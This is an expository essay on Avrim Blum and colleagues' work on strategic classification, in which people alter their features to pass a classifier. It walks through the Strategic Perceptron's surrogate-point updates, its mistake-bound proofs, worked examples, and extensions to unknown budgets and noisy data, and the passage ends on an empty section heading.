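# Avrim Blum's Work on Strategic Classification and the Strategic Perceptron

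## Learning when people change their features to be accepted

Strategic classification is the study of how to learn a decision rule when people can change what they report in order to pass. In a standard example, a bank finds that past borrowers with several credit cards repaid more reliably, so it counts the number of cards in an applicant's favour. Once applicants know this, some open extra cards before they apply. Their scores rise but their ability to repay does not change, so the number of cards no longer predicts repayment well. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) use this example to introduce the problem in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*. The same thing happens in college admissions when applicants pay for test preparation.

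Avrim Blum, a computer scientist who is Chief Academic Officer and Interim President of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, works on machine learning theory, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory. Blum's papers on strategic classification include *The Strategic Perceptron* by Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2021), which adapts the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, to people who game it. Blum's later work covers general classifiers, people with unequal means and people who really improve.

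### The game

In this literature, an agent is a person the rule judges, and features are the numbers that describe the agent. Manipulation, or gaming, is a change of features that gets the agent a better decision without changing whether the agent deserves it. A change that makes the agent more deserving, such as learning the material instead of the test, is improvement and needs a different model. The learner is whoever sets the rule, here the bank or the algorithm it runs.

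In each round, the learner commits to a rule, and then an agent arrives with true features z and a true label, which is positive if the agent deserves acceptance and negative otherwise. The agent knows the rule and chooses which features x to report. The learner sees only x, decides whether to accept the agent, and then finds out the true label. A wrong decision counts as a mistake, after which the learner may revise the rule before the next agent arrives. This is a Stackelberg game, the economists' term for a game in which one side commits and the other reacts.

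In *The Strategic Perceptron*, acceptance is worth 1 to every agent and rejection 0. Each agent presents the features x that maximise this value minus the cost of moving from its true features z to x. Agents whose true features would be accepted therefore stay where they are. The others move to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is at most 1. If it is more than 1, they stay where they are and are rejected.

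Qualified agents manipulate their features too, and a good rule may depend on it. Suppose the only feature is a test score, inflating it costs 0.1 per point, and people whose true score is 60 or above are qualified. A pass mark of 60 then lets in everyone with a true score of 50 or above. A pass mark of 70 makes no mistakes, but only because qualified people with true scores between 60 and 70 inflate their scores to reach it.

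An agent in this example will move at most 10 points. This limit is the manipulation budget, α, which equals the value of acceptance divided by the cost per unit of distance. With more than one feature, it matters how distance is measured, and Ahmadi and colleagues consider two ways of measuring it.

- Under Euclidean (ℓ2) costs, the agent pays c times the straight-line distance between z and x, so α = 1/c in every direction. This suits actions that shift several features at once. The cheapest way to pass is to go straight at the boundary between acceptance and rejection.
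- Under weighted ℓ1 costs, each feature i has its own price cᵢ, and the agent pays the sum of cᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ| over all features. The budget is then αᵢ = 1/cᵢ for each feature separately. This suits cases where each feature has its own action, as a preparation course has for a test score.

Agents behave differently under weighted ℓ1 costs and Euclidean costs. Suppose a rule awards 2 points per unit of the first feature and 1 point per unit of the second, and that raising the first by one unit costs 0.5 and raising the second costs 0.2. Under weighted ℓ1 costs, the agent gains 4 points per unit of cost through the first feature and 5 through the second, so it inflates only the second, although the rule gives that feature less weight. Under Euclidean costs, the agent would change both features, in the proportion 2 to 1.

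The learner uses a linear rule with a list of weights w, one per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product w·x, and in the simplest case the learner accepts when it is at least zero. The points where it equals zero form the boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that some ideal weights w* separate the true feature vectors z, with z·w* at least 1 for every qualified agent and at most −1 for every unqualified one. The distance from the boundary for w* to the nearest true feature vector is then at least 1/|w*|, where |w*| is the length of w*. This distance is called the margin, γ, and a larger margin makes the problem easier.

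### From spam filters to applicants

Early work on learning from manipulated data modeled opponents rather than applicants. Several models, starting with one by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, assumed a zero-sum game, in which the learner loses whatever the manipulator gains. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, thought this too pessimistic, since a fraudster wants profit and has no interest in the filter's errors as such. They also doubted models in which both sides move simultaneously, because a spammer can probe a filter before writing the next message. In their model, the learner moves first. A single player representing all email senders, legitimate and abusive, then shifts the data at a cost that grows with the squared Euclidean distance.

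*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and let each individual choose separately. In its main example, a school finds that the number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor of a student's success. If the school used this number for admissions, parents could buy books just to raise it, without reading them. Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent this, but secrets leak, and outsiders can infer much about the rules from the decisions. Hardt and colleagues therefore looked for rules that stay accurate even when everyone knows them.

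In the idealised version of their game, the learner knows the distribution of true features, everyone's true label and the cost of every move, which is the same for all agents. The "strategic maximum" is the best accuracy the learner can reach once agents have responded. In the learning version, the learner still knows the costs but has only a sample of people, with their labels and their features before any gaming.

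Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can come as close as one likes to the strategic maximum when costs are separable. Roughly, this means that each state has a number, and moving costs the increase in that number, or nothing if it falls. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. This makes the problem easy because agents who need to move will choose the accepted state with the lowest number, so only that number affects who gets in. The learner can therefore look for a single threshold by trying candidates on the sample. The method works even when the true labels follow a pattern that is computationally hard to learn. On review-spam data from the Brazilian social network Apontador, it also beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

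For general costs, getting close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard, even if the learner knows every true label and the cost is a proper distance. This means that no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on all inputs unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which no algorithm can always find in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. Both cost models in *The Strategic Perceptron* are distances, and a distance is never separable because it is the same in both directions, so the easy case of separable costs does not cover them. The hardness result does not settle them either, because it concerns arbitrary distances and labels that need not follow any simple rule.

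### Learning without clean data

A sample collected before agents start manipulating their features is hard to get. In the online setting, agents arrive in any order, and each responds to the current rule. Rejecting everyone for a while would remove the reason to manipulate but would not give the learner a representative sample, because the early arrivals may be very different from the later ones.

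Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) were the first to study this setting, in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*. Their learner knows neither the agents' true features nor their costs, which may differ from agent to agent. They measured success by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed rule would have had if agents had responded to that rule. They assumed that only unqualified agents manipulate, because they did not want a spam filter whose accuracy depends on honest senders altering their mail.

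The agents of Dong and colleagues want the highest score they can get, whatever the decision, so an applicant who has already passed will still change their features to pass by more. This assumption is odd for loans, but it makes the mathematics smooth. If the cost of changing features rises faster than the distance moved (as its square, for example), the learner's loss is a convex function of the weights, and the learner can find the minimum by small steps downhill. When a fixed share of agents manipulate, regret (the learner's total excess loss) after n rounds grows no faster than n^(3/4), so the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. The approach fails when cost is simply proportional to distance, because agents then either stay put or gain by moving without limit.

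Ahmadi and colleagues use costs proportional to distance, and their agents stop moving as soon as they pass. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, treats the distinction between agents who value the score and agents who value only the decision as one of the main divisions in the field. Valuing only the decision is more realistic for a loan, but it makes learning much harder because a small change in the boundary can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose agents will move at most α = 0.5. A rejected agent 0.49 from the boundary moves to it and is accepted, while one at 0.51 does not move at all. If the learner tilts the boundary slightly, some agent's distance may fall from 0.51 to 0.49. That agent's reported features then shift by about half a unit, and the decision flips. A learner using gradient descent cannot anticipate this, since the loss is flat until the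 point where it jumps.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, also face these jumps. Their agents can report anything within a distance δ of the truth, and the learner's loss is its number of mistakes. In one of their examples, reported data mislead a learner choosing between two rules, A and B, even though the true features are separable by a margin. Rule A misclassifies about 20% of agents when they respond to it, and rule B about 25% when they respond to B, so A is better. But on the reports agents make under A, B would be wrong only 5% of the time, so a learner who trusts the data switches to B and does worse. On the reports agents make under B, A would be wrong 90% of the time, so the learner has no reason to switch back.

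Their algorithm, Grinder, gets around this by using each report to limit what the agent could have reported under other rules. The true features lie within δ of the report, so anything the agent could have reported lies within 2δ of it. The learner therefore knows what the decision would have been under every rule whose boundary is more than 2δ from the report. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, times a factor that depends on how finely the reports divide the space of possible rules. Ahmadi and colleagues object that this worst-case regret can become arbitrarily large when the reports of qualified and unqualified agents overlap, even if their true features do not.

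Ahmadi and colleagues give a mistake bound, which limits the total number of errors regardless of the sequence's length or order. This requires stronger assumptions. The true features must be separable by a margin, and agents must respond exactly as the utility model predicts, whereas Podimata points out that the results of Chen and colleagues hold for any report within δ. The stronger assumptions seem reasonable if one wants to isolate the effect of manipulation, but they make the result depend heavily on agents calculating correctly.

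### The classical Perceptron

Ahmadi and colleagues adapt the perceptron algorithm, which goes back to Frank Rosenblatt's work in the late 1950s. Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963) gave a short proof that the algorithm stops making errors. The original algorithm assumes that agents don't change their features, so x = z. The learner starts with all weights at zero, accepts an agent when w·x is at least zero, and changes the weights only after a mistake. If it wrongly rejects a qualified agent, it adds the agent's features to the weights, so w becomes w + x. If it wrongly accepts an unqualified agent, it subtracts them, so w becomes w − x. Each update moves the misjudged agent's score in the right direction.

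If no feature vector is longer than R, the Perceptron makes at most R²|w*|² mistakes, or (R/γ)², where γ is the margin. With R = 10 and a margin of 1, the limit is 100 mistakes, and halving the margin raises it to 400. The limit does not depend on the number of features.

The proof tracks two quantities.

1. The dot product w·w* measures progress towards the ideal weights. When the learner adds a qualified agent's x, it grows by x·w*, which is at least 1. Subtracting an unqualified agent's x has the same effect, because there x·w* is at most −1. After M mistakes, w·w* is at least M.
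2. The squared length |w|² measures how large the weights have become. Adding x changes it by 2w·x + |x|². The learner had rejected this agent, so w·x was negative, and the increase is at most |x|², hence at most R². The other kind of mistake works the same way. After M mistakes, |w| is at most R√M.

A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so M ≤ w·w* ≤ |w||w*| ≤ R√M|w*|. Dividing by √M and squaring gives M ≤ R²|w*|².

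Manipulation breaks the first step. An unqualified agent who moves a distance α towards acceptance can raise x·w* by as much as α/γ. If α is larger than the margin, the reported features may fall on the qualified side of the ideal boundary, and subtracting them from w then reduces w·w*. The classical Perceptron can therefore cycle between bad rules forever, with no limit on the number of mistakes.

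## How the Strategic Perceptron works

Three agents are enough to make the classical Perceptron cycle. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, every agent has two features and a manipulation budget of α = 0.5. Agents A at (−1, 0) and C at (−0.5, −1) are unqualified, and agent B at (0, −1) is qualified. A arrives first, then B and C take turns.

1. The weights start at zero, so the learner accepts A. This is a mistake, and subtracting A's features gives w = (1, 0). The learner now accepts anyone whose first feature is at least zero.
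2. B passes without moving. C is 0.5 short, which is just within its budget, so it moves to (0, −1) and passes as well. The learner subtracts C's report and gets w = (1, 1).
3. When B comes back, it is about 0.71 from the new boundary and cannot afford to move. The learner wrongly rejects it and adds its features, which brings the weights back to (1, 0).

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as B and C keep arriving, and from C's first visit onwards every decision is wrong.

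The weights w* = (4, −1) separate the agents' true features with a margin of about 0.24, but the Perceptron fails because C, once it has moved, reports the same features that B really has. The learner subtracts (0, −1) when C arrives and adds it back when B arrives, so the updates cancel and it makes no progress. No rule can classify two identical reports differently, but a better rule would keep C from moving. With w = (1, 0.5), for instance, B is about 0.45 from the boundary and can reach it, while A and C are both about 0.89 away and cannot. This rule makes no mistakes on the three agents, but the Perceptron's updates never lead to it.

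Letting the boundary move away from the origin may not fix this. The usual method is to give every agent an extra feature that always equals 1. The weight on this feature, called the bias, works as an adjustable pass mark. A suitable rule of this kind always exists, because if a boundary separates the true features, shifting it by α makes up for the manipulation. But the learner may fail to find it, as a second example from Ahmadi and colleagues shows. A is at (−1, 0) and C at (0.5, 0), both unqualified, and B is at (1, 0) and qualified. After the mistake on A, the learner accepts anyone whose first feature is at least 1. B passes without manipulating, and C moves to (1, 0) and passes too. Subtracting C's report, with its extra 1, leaves a rule that rejects everybody. The learner then rejects B, adds the same numbers back and returns to a pass mark of 1. Any pass mark above 1 and up to 1.5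 would have been right, since B could reach it and C could not.

### Raising the threshold

The Strategic Perceptron does not try to learn the shift from the data. If the learner knows α, it can calculate the shift. It accepts an agent when

x·w/|w| ≥ α.

The left-hand side is the distance from the line w·x = 0 to the reported features, counted as negative on the rejecting side. Dividing by |w| matters because the weights grow as the learner updates them, so a fixed threshold for w·x would correspond to a shrinking distance while the budget α stays the same.

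The formula makes no sense while all the weights are zero, so the learner begins by accepting everyone, which gives agents no reason to manipulate their features. The first mistake is therefore on an unqualified agent who reported its true features, and the learner subtracts those features from the weights as usual. From then on, the learner uses the raised threshold, and agents respond according to how far their true features lie from the line w·x = 0.

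| True distance from the line | What the agent does | Reported distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Stays, because the threshold is more than α away | Below 0 | Reject |
| From 0 to just under α | Moves in the direction of w until it reaches the threshold | Exactly α | Accept |
| α or more | Stays, because it passes already | α or more | Accept |

Manipulated reports lie only on the threshold, because moving further adds manipulation cost without any benefit, and stopping short gains the agent nothing. For the same reason, no report falls strictly between 0 and α, a strip that Ahmadi and colleagues call the "forbidden region". An agent whose true features are in the strip is close enough to move to the threshold, and an agent from outside the strip has no reason to stop inside it.

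The decision also depends only on which side of the line w·x = 0 the agent's true features lie. Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025) state in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* that applying the raised threshold to reports gives the same decisions as applying a threshold of zero to true features. Weights that separate the true features therefore classify every agent correctly after manipulation. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove this for a wider class of costs in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*. Balcan and Beyhaghi also point out that the learner can treat any rejected agent's report as its true features.

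In the first example, the raised threshold alone is enough to prevent further mistakes after the one on A. The weights are then (1, 0), and the learner accepts anyone whose first feature is at least 0.5. B can just reach this threshold, but C would have to move a full unit, so it stays where it is.

### Correcting the reports

Raising the threshold is not always enough to stop the cycle. If B and C are placed half a unit further right, at (0.5, −1) and (0, −1), and A stays where it was, the true features are still separable, now by w* = (4, 1). After the mistake on A, the weights are again (1, 0). B passes without moving, and C passes by moving to B's position. If the learner subtracts the features C reported, the weights become (0.5, 1). The learner then rejects B and adds B's features, which returns the weights to (1, 0) and restarts the cycle.

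To escape, the learner needs an estimate closer to C's true features. Under Euclidean costs, every agent who moves goes in the direction of w, so the learner can infer the direction of C's move but not its distance. An agent who reports a point on the threshold may have started anywhere on a segment of length α behind it, or may not have moved.

Ahmadi and colleagues deal with this by assuming the largest possible move. When the learner wrongly accepts an agent whose report lies on the threshold, it replaces the report x with the surrogate point

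x̃ = x − αw/|w|.

This gives three kinds of update.

- After wrongly rejecting a qualified agent, the learner adds x to the weights.
- After wrongly accepting an unqualified agent whose report is beyond the threshold, it subtracts x.
- After wrongly accepting an unqualified agent whose report is on the threshold, it subtracts x̃.

Qualified agents also manipulate, but they need no such correction. If a qualified agent moves to the threshold, the learner correctly accepts it and does not change the weights. If the learner rejects a qualified agent, that agent has not moved, so x is its true feature vector.

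Shen and colleagues, who call the surrogate point "proxy data", show that it is the agent's true feature vector projected onto the line w·x = 0. It usually differs from the true vector because most agents do not need their whole budget to reach the threshold. The correction moves these agents back too far, which makes them look less deserving than they are.

To see what this does to the margin, let α = 0.5 again, with unqualified agents D at (−1, 0) and E at (0.2, −1) and a qualified agent F at (1, −0.2). The weights w* = (1.25, 1.25) separate F from D and E.

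D arrives first. The learner accepts it by mistake, and the weights become (1, 0). E is 0.2 past the line w·x = 0, so it moves 0.3 to reach the threshold and reports (0.5, −1). The learner wrongly accepts it. The surrogate point is (0.5, −1) − 0.5·(1, 0) = (0, −1), which is 0.2 to the left of E's true position. Subtracting this point from the weights gives w = (1, 1). The learner now rejects D and E and accepts F, and none of them moves. The learner has made two mistakes and will make no more on these agents.

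The dot product of w* with E's true features is −1, as the margin requires. With the raw report it is only −0.625, so the manipulation has reduced the margin. With the surrogate point it is −1.25, so the correction more than restores the margin, even though the learner never observes E's true features.

In this case the learner could have used the raw report and ended up with w = (0.5, 1), which also classifies the three agents correctly. Raw reports don't work for the shifted agents A, B and C, because the dot product of C's raw report with w* is +1, on the qualified side, so subtracting it undoes earlier progress. C's surrogate point is (0, −1), whose dot product with w* is −1. If the learner uses it, the weights go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), (1.5, 0), (1.5, 1), (2, 0) and finally (2, 1), which classifies all three agents correctly after six mistakes, counting the first one on A.

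### Why the mistakes must stop

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the Strategic Perceptron makes at most (R + α)²|w*|² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest true feature vector. As in the classical proof, they track w·w* and |w|². Manipulation disrupts the steady growth of w·w*, so they show that using the surrogate point restores it without making |w|² grow too fast.

Here x̃ denotes the vector the learner uses in an update, which is either a surrogate point or an ordinary report. The first lemma states that x̃ keeps the original margin, meaning that x̃·w* is at least 1 for a qualified agent and at most −1 for an unqualified one. It also states that w·w* is never negative. Each claim depends on the other, so the proof is by induction.

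1. The first mistake is on an unqualified agent with true features z, and the new weights are −z. Since z·w* is at most −1, w·w* is now at least 1.
2. Suppose that w·w* is not negative when the next mistake happens. If x̃ is the agent's true feature vector, the margin holds by assumption. The only other case is an unqualified agent who has moved some distance β, between 0 and α, to reach the threshold. Its report is z + βw/|w|, so the surrogate point is z − (α − β)w/|w|. Taking the dot product with w* gives

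   x̃·w* = z·w* − (α − β)(w·w*)/|w|.

The first term is at most −1. Although β is unknown to the learner, α − β and w·w* are both nonnegative, so the second term cannot raise the total, and x̃·w* is at most −1. The update adds x̃ for a qualified agent and subtracts it for an unqualified one. In both cases w·w* rises by at least 1, so it stays nonnegative and the same argument applies to the next mistake.

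The second step explains why it is safe to move an agent back too far. As long as the angle between w and w* is at most 90 degrees, moving an agent back along w also moves it away from the qualified side of the ideal boundary.

The second lemma limits how fast the weights grow. As before, adding x̃ changes |w|² by 2w·x̃ + |x̃|², and subtracting it reverses the sign of the first term. If the learner wrongly rejected a qualified agent, the report was below the threshold. No report lies strictly between 0 and α, so w·x̃ is at most zero. If the learner wrongly accepted an unqualified agent, w·x̃ is positive for a report beyond the threshold. For a report on the threshold, the surrogate point lies on the line w·x = 0, so w·x̃ is zero. The w·x̃ term therefore never increases |w|², which grows by at most |x̃|² per mistake. Ahmadi and colleagues bound the length of x̃ by R + α.

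The rest of the proof is the same as in the classical case, with R + α in place of R, so the number of mistakes M is at most (R + α)²|w*|².

The learner moves the report back by exactly α because no other correction guarantees both lemmas for every agent. With a smaller correction, such as half of α, the first lemma would fail for some agents who had used their whole budget. With a larger one, the surrogate point would land on the rejecting side of the line. Then w·x̃ would be negative, and subtracting x̃ could make the weights grow faster than the second lemma allows.

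Shen and colleagues give another description of the result, in which the learner's rule misclassifies a report exactly when the classical Perceptron's rule, with its threshold of zero, misclassifies the corresponding surrogate point. The Strategic Perceptron thus amounts to the classical Perceptron run on corrected data. The corrected data keep the full margin even when the reports can't be separated, as when B and C report the same point.

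### How much manipulation costs the learner

Ahmadi and colleagues assume that α is at most R, so their limit on mistakes is at most four times the classical limit of R²|w*|². The difference is usually smaller. With R = 10 and a margin γ of 1, a budget of α = 2 raises the limit from 100 mistakes to 144, even though agents can then move twice the width of the margin. The increase depends on how α compares with R, so a budget much larger than the margin raises the limit only slightly if it is small relative to R.

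The R + α in the second half of the proof can be replaced with R. The learner updates on either the agent's true feature vector, whose length is at most R, or the surrogate point, which is a projection of that vector and so is no longer than it. Manipulated reports can be longer than R, but the learner never uses them uncorrected. When the learner knows α and costs are Euclidean, the limit is therefore R²|w*|², the same as in the classical setting without manipulation.

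For agents D, E and F, |w*|² is 3.125 and R is about 1.02. The published limit is 7 mistakes and the tighter limit is 3, and the learner made 2. For the shifted agents A, B and C, the two limits are 44 and 21, and the learner made 6.

Shen and colleagues reach almost the same result as Ahmadi and colleagues, but use tools from convex optimisation. In the notation used here, their limit is ((R + α)² + 1)/γ². They note that a more careful analysis would remove the extra 1/γ².

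The proof requires agents to move in the direction of w itself, because the learner can then correct their reports without knowing how far they have moved. For the same reason, the surrogate point does not make the method of adding a bias work. As Shen and colleagues point out, agents can change their real features but not the extra feature that always equals 1. They therefore no longer move in the direction of the full list of weights. The updates may keep the full list within 90 degrees of the ideal one while the part that agents respond to points the wrong way. Moving an unqualified agent back along that part could then make it look more qualified, and the first lemma would fail.

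## Unknown costs, noisy data and the limits of the guarantee

The limit of (R + α)²|w*|² mistakes assumes that moving costs the same in every direction, that all agents have the same budget α, and that the learner knows α. It also assumes that the ideal boundary passes through the origin and that it separates the true features without error. Ahmadi and colleagues relax all of these assumptions except the last, and each change raises the limit. The figures below use R = 10, γ = 1 and α = 2 unless stated otherwise, which makes the basic limit 144.

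### A separate price for each feature

Under weighted ℓ1 costs, an agent who spends the whole budget on feature i can raise it by αᵢ, which adds αᵢwᵢ to the score w·x. The agent therefore changes only the feature with the largest αᵢwᵢ. In the earlier example, with weights of 2 and 1 and per-unit costs of 0.5 and 0.2, these products are 4 and 5, so the learner raises the pass mark for w·x from 0 to 5. If the learner wrongly accepts an agent who scores exactly 5, it subtracts α₂ = 5 from that agent's second feature to get the surrogate point.

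This fails if two features tie. If the second feature's cost were 0.25, both products would be 4, and the learner could not identify which feature an agent had changed. After every update, the learner therefore adds a small amount to the weight of one of the best features, so that agents have only one best choice.

Negative weights cause a different problem. Suppose a higher income makes people more likely to repay, but the learner's current weight on income is negative. Agents would then understate their income. To undo this, the learner would have to raise the income in an unqualified agent's surrogate point. That makes the agent look more qualified by the ideal rule, so the point could lose its margin. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that no ideal weight is negative, so more of a feature never counts against anyone. They also set any negative weight to zero after each update. The assumption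 is reasonable for loans and admissions, and the learner can reverse the sign of a feature such as missed payments. But this requires knowing the right direction for every feature in advance, which is unnecessary under Euclidean costs.

With d features, and with α now the largest of the budgets, the limit is (1 + (d + 1)(R + α)²)|w*|², or 3,025 mistakes for 20 features. The factor d + 1 appears because the proof allows for each corrected weight to make w longer. Replacing a negative weight with zero makes w shorter, so the extra terms are unnecessary. Without them, the limit is (1 + (R + α)²)|w*|², or 145 mistakes for any number of features. Shen and colleagues build the same correction into their generalised Strategic Perceptron and also get better bounds from it.

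### Unknown and unequal budgets

If the learner does not know α, it can run the Strategic Perceptron with a guess α′ and watch for signs that the guess is wrong.

- **The guess is too high.** Suppose the real budget is 2 and the guess is 5. An agent 1 unit past the line w·x = 0 would have to move 4 units to pass. It cannot afford this, so it stays where it is, inside the strip between 0 and α′ that should be empty. One such report proves that the guess is too high. Until one appears, the learner makes at most (R + α′)²|w*|² mistakes, because moving agents back too far does no harm.
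- **The guess is slightly too low.** If α′ is below α by no more than γ/2, the surrogate points lose at most half the margin. Each mistake then adds at least 1/2 to w·w* instead of 1, which quadruples the limit to 4(R + α′ + γ/2)²|w*|². For a guess of 2, this is 625 mistakes.
- **The guess is much too low.** No single report reveals this, so the learner counts its mistakes. If they exceed the limit for a slightly low guess, α′ must be more than γ/2 too low.

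The learner can tell in which direction its guess is wrong, so it can use binary search. It considers values between 0 and R that are γ/2 apart, and each failed guess rules out about half of those that remain. With R = 10 and γ = 1 there are about 20 values, so about five rounds are enough. The total number of mistakes is at most a constant times R²|w*|² log(R|w*|). The learner does not need to know the margin either. It can start by assuming a margin of 2R and halve it whenever the mistakes exceed the limit for that margin. Each halving roughly quadruples the limit, so most of the mistakes come from the last attempt and the total stays of the same order.

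The search depends on exact responses even more than the basic algorithm does. If one agent misjudges its costs and stops inside the strip, the learner discards a guess that may have been right, and binary search never returns to it.

The method does not carry over to weighted ℓ1 costs, except when agents can change only one feature. The learner needs to know each feature's cost to predict which feature agents will change, and that feature can change when the classifier's weights do. Ahmadi and colleagues left the general case as an open problem. Shen and colleagues assume known costs, so they do not address it. Balcan and Beyhaghi conjecture that their algorithm, described below, extends to unknown costs and to weighted ℓ1 costs.

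The same algorithm works when agents' budgets differ slightly. If every budget lies between α_min and α_min + γ/2, the learner can use α_min for everyone, which is the same as guessing the budget slightly too low. The limit on mistakes is therefore 4(R + α_min + γ/2)²|w*|². (The published corollary omits the square, but the proposition it follows from includes it.) For example, if the margin is 1 and the smallest budget is 2, budgets can be as large as 2.5. The allowed range shrinks with the margin, so it is narrowest in the hardest problems. Handling larger differences between agents requires other methods.

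### A boundary away from the origin

Learners usually add a bias to learn a boundary that doesn't pass through the origin, but under Euclidean costs this can make the Strategic Perceptron fail. Shen and colleagues prove that a bias works if the margin is larger than the budget. It also works under weighted ℓ1 costs, because agents change one feature at a time and the learner can treat the extra feature that represents the bias as having an infinite cost to change.

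For the remaining Euclidean cases, Ahmadi and colleagues move the origin instead.

1. The learner accepts everyone until it makes a mistake, which gives it the true features of an unqualified agent. It then rejects everyone until it makes another mistake, which gives it those of a qualified agent. Neither agent had any reason to manipulate.
2. The ideal boundary crosses the straight line between these two agents at an unknown point. The learner tries points along the line that are γ/2 apart, so at least one of them is within γ/2 of the crossing.
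3. It takes each point in turn as the origin and runs the Strategic Perceptron from there. If the point is close enough to the crossing, at least half the margin remains, and the learner makes at most 4(2R + α)²|w*|² mistakes. If it makes more, it goes on to the next point.

The learner tries at most 4R/γ points, so it makes at most 16R(2R + α)²|w*|³ mistakes in total, which is of order R³|w*|³. In the running example the bound is 77,440 mistakes. The learner cannot speed this up with binary search, because when it makes too many mistakes at a point, it learns that the point is wrong but not which side of the boundary the point is on.

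Ahmadi and colleagues asked whether the cubic limit could be reduced to order R²|w*|². Shen and colleagues come within a logarithmic factor of this with a different algorithm, which keeps every report, corrected as in the Strategic Perceptron. After each round, it finds the boundary that separates the corrected reports of qualified and unqualified agents by the widest margin. They prove that the weights of this boundary are always within 90 degrees of the ideal ones, the property that an ordinary bias can destroy.

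The number of mistakes is limited because each one shrinks the widest margin by at least a fixed proportion, and the margin can never fall below γ. For Euclidean costs, the theorem limits mistakes to about 8(R + α)²|w*|² ln((R + α)/γ), or roughly 2,900 in the example. The learner does not need γ as an input, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, and the problem grows as more agents arrive.

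### One bad agent

All these results assume that some linear rule separates the true features perfectly. Real data rarely allow this, since some people with excellent records default. The classical Perceptron still performs well on such data if it sees the true features. The number of mistakes it makes is at most R²|w*|² plus twice the total hinge loss, which adds up how far each agent falls short of the required margin. A qualified agent contributes 1 − z·w* to this loss and an unqualified one 1 + z·w*, or nothing if the result is negative.

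The Strategic Perceptron can make unlimited mistakes even when the total hinge loss is finite. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the budget is α = 5. An unqualified agent N at (4, 3) arrives once, and four others then take turns forever. U₁ at (−1, −7) and U₂ at (−1, 7) are unqualified, and Q₁ at (3, 2) and Q₂ at (3, −2) are qualified. The weights w* = (1, 0), used with the raised threshold, misclassify only N. The total hinge loss is 5 however long the sequence runs, so the classical Perceptron would make at most 60 mistakes on the true features. The Strategic Perceptron first accepts N by mistake, which makes its weights (−4, −3). Its weights then repeat in a cycle, and it keeps making mistakes forever.

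| Agent | Decision | Update | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | Wrongly accepted | Subtract surrogate point (3, −4) | (−7, 1) |
| Q₁ | Wrongly rejected | Add (3, 2) | (−4, 3) |
| U₂ | Wrongly accepted | Subtract surrogate point (3, 4) | (−7, −1) |
| Q₂ | Wrongly rejected | Add (3, −2) | (−4, −3) |

The learner gets every decision wrong, even though N never returns. Moving an agent back too far is safe only while w·w* is not negative, and the mistake on N makes it −4. After that, moving agents back too far is harmful. U₁ does not manipulate, but its true features lie exactly on the threshold, so the learner moves it back by 5. This changes its first feature from −1 to 3, and the ideal rule would then classify it as qualified.

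The order of arrival matters. If Q₁ came before U₁ in the first pass and U₂ followed them, the weights would reach (1, −1) after three more mistakes. w·w* would then be positive, so the usual guarantee would apply from then on.

Ahmadi and colleagues can bound the number of mistakes in terms of the hinge loss of the surrogate points. This bound is little help here, because the surrogate points add 8 to the loss in every pass. Ahmadi and colleagues left open whether there is a bound in terms of the true features.

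### Two ways to handle noise

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang get such a limit by accepting everyone in some rounds, picked at random, so that the learner sees true features throughout the sequence. The learner divides the T rounds into K blocks of equal length and picks one round at random in each block. In that round it accepts everyone and uses the agent's true features for an ordinary Perceptron update, without surrogate points. In all other rounds it uses the current weights with the threshold raised by α. The rounds in which it accepts everyone cost at most K mistakes. Since the learner picks them at random, each Perceptron error on them stands for about T/K errors in the other rounds. More blocks therefore mean more mistakes of the first kind and fewer of the second. The best balance is K = √T·R|w*|, and the expected number of mistakes is then at most

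2·(hinge loss) + 2√T·R|w*|.

For N and the other four agents, this gives at most about 1,420 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and about 14,150 in a million. The share of wrong decisions tends to zero, whereas the Strategic Perceptron would be wrong every time. But the limit grows with the number of rounds even if the data contain no noise, so the earlier guarantee is stronger where it applies. The learner must also know α, and the proof assumes that the sequence of agents is fixed in advance, though Ahmadi, Blum and Yang remark that a similar result holds without this assumption. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would accept about 700 agents without looking at their features, which a bank might not be willing to do.

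Balcan and Beyhaghi instead get true features from the agents the learner rejects, who never manipulate. They also assume that labels take work to obtain, as when an expert has to review each application. The learner therefore requests labels only for rejected agents in a narrow band near the line w·x = 0, where a label is likely to be informative. If such an agent turns out to be qualified, the learner tilts the weights towards the agent's features. The algorithm works in stages, and each stage halves the upper bound on the angle between the learner's weights and the best ones.

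Ignoring accepted agents would normally bias the learner. Balcan and Beyhaghi avoid this by assuming that true features are spread uniformly over a ball centred on the origin and that the best boundary passes through its centre. Every accepted agent then has a mirror image on the rejected side that carries the same information. With high probability, the final rule disagrees with the best linear rule on at most a share ε of agents. The learner needs about d·ln(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, and makes about that many more mistakes than the best rule. Halving ε requires only about 0.7d more labels. The learner must know the manipulation cost, and the share of agents whose labels contradict the best rule must be somewhat smaller than ε.

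Balcan and Beyhaghi say that this resolves the open problem about noise. I consider it a partial answer, because the original question concerned agents arriving in any order, and random draws from a uniform distribution exclude sequences like the one above. The result of Ahmadi, Blum and Yang covers any fixed order, but with an added √T term. Neither result gives a limit that depends only on the margin and the hinge loss of the true features.

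### Who pays for the higher threshold

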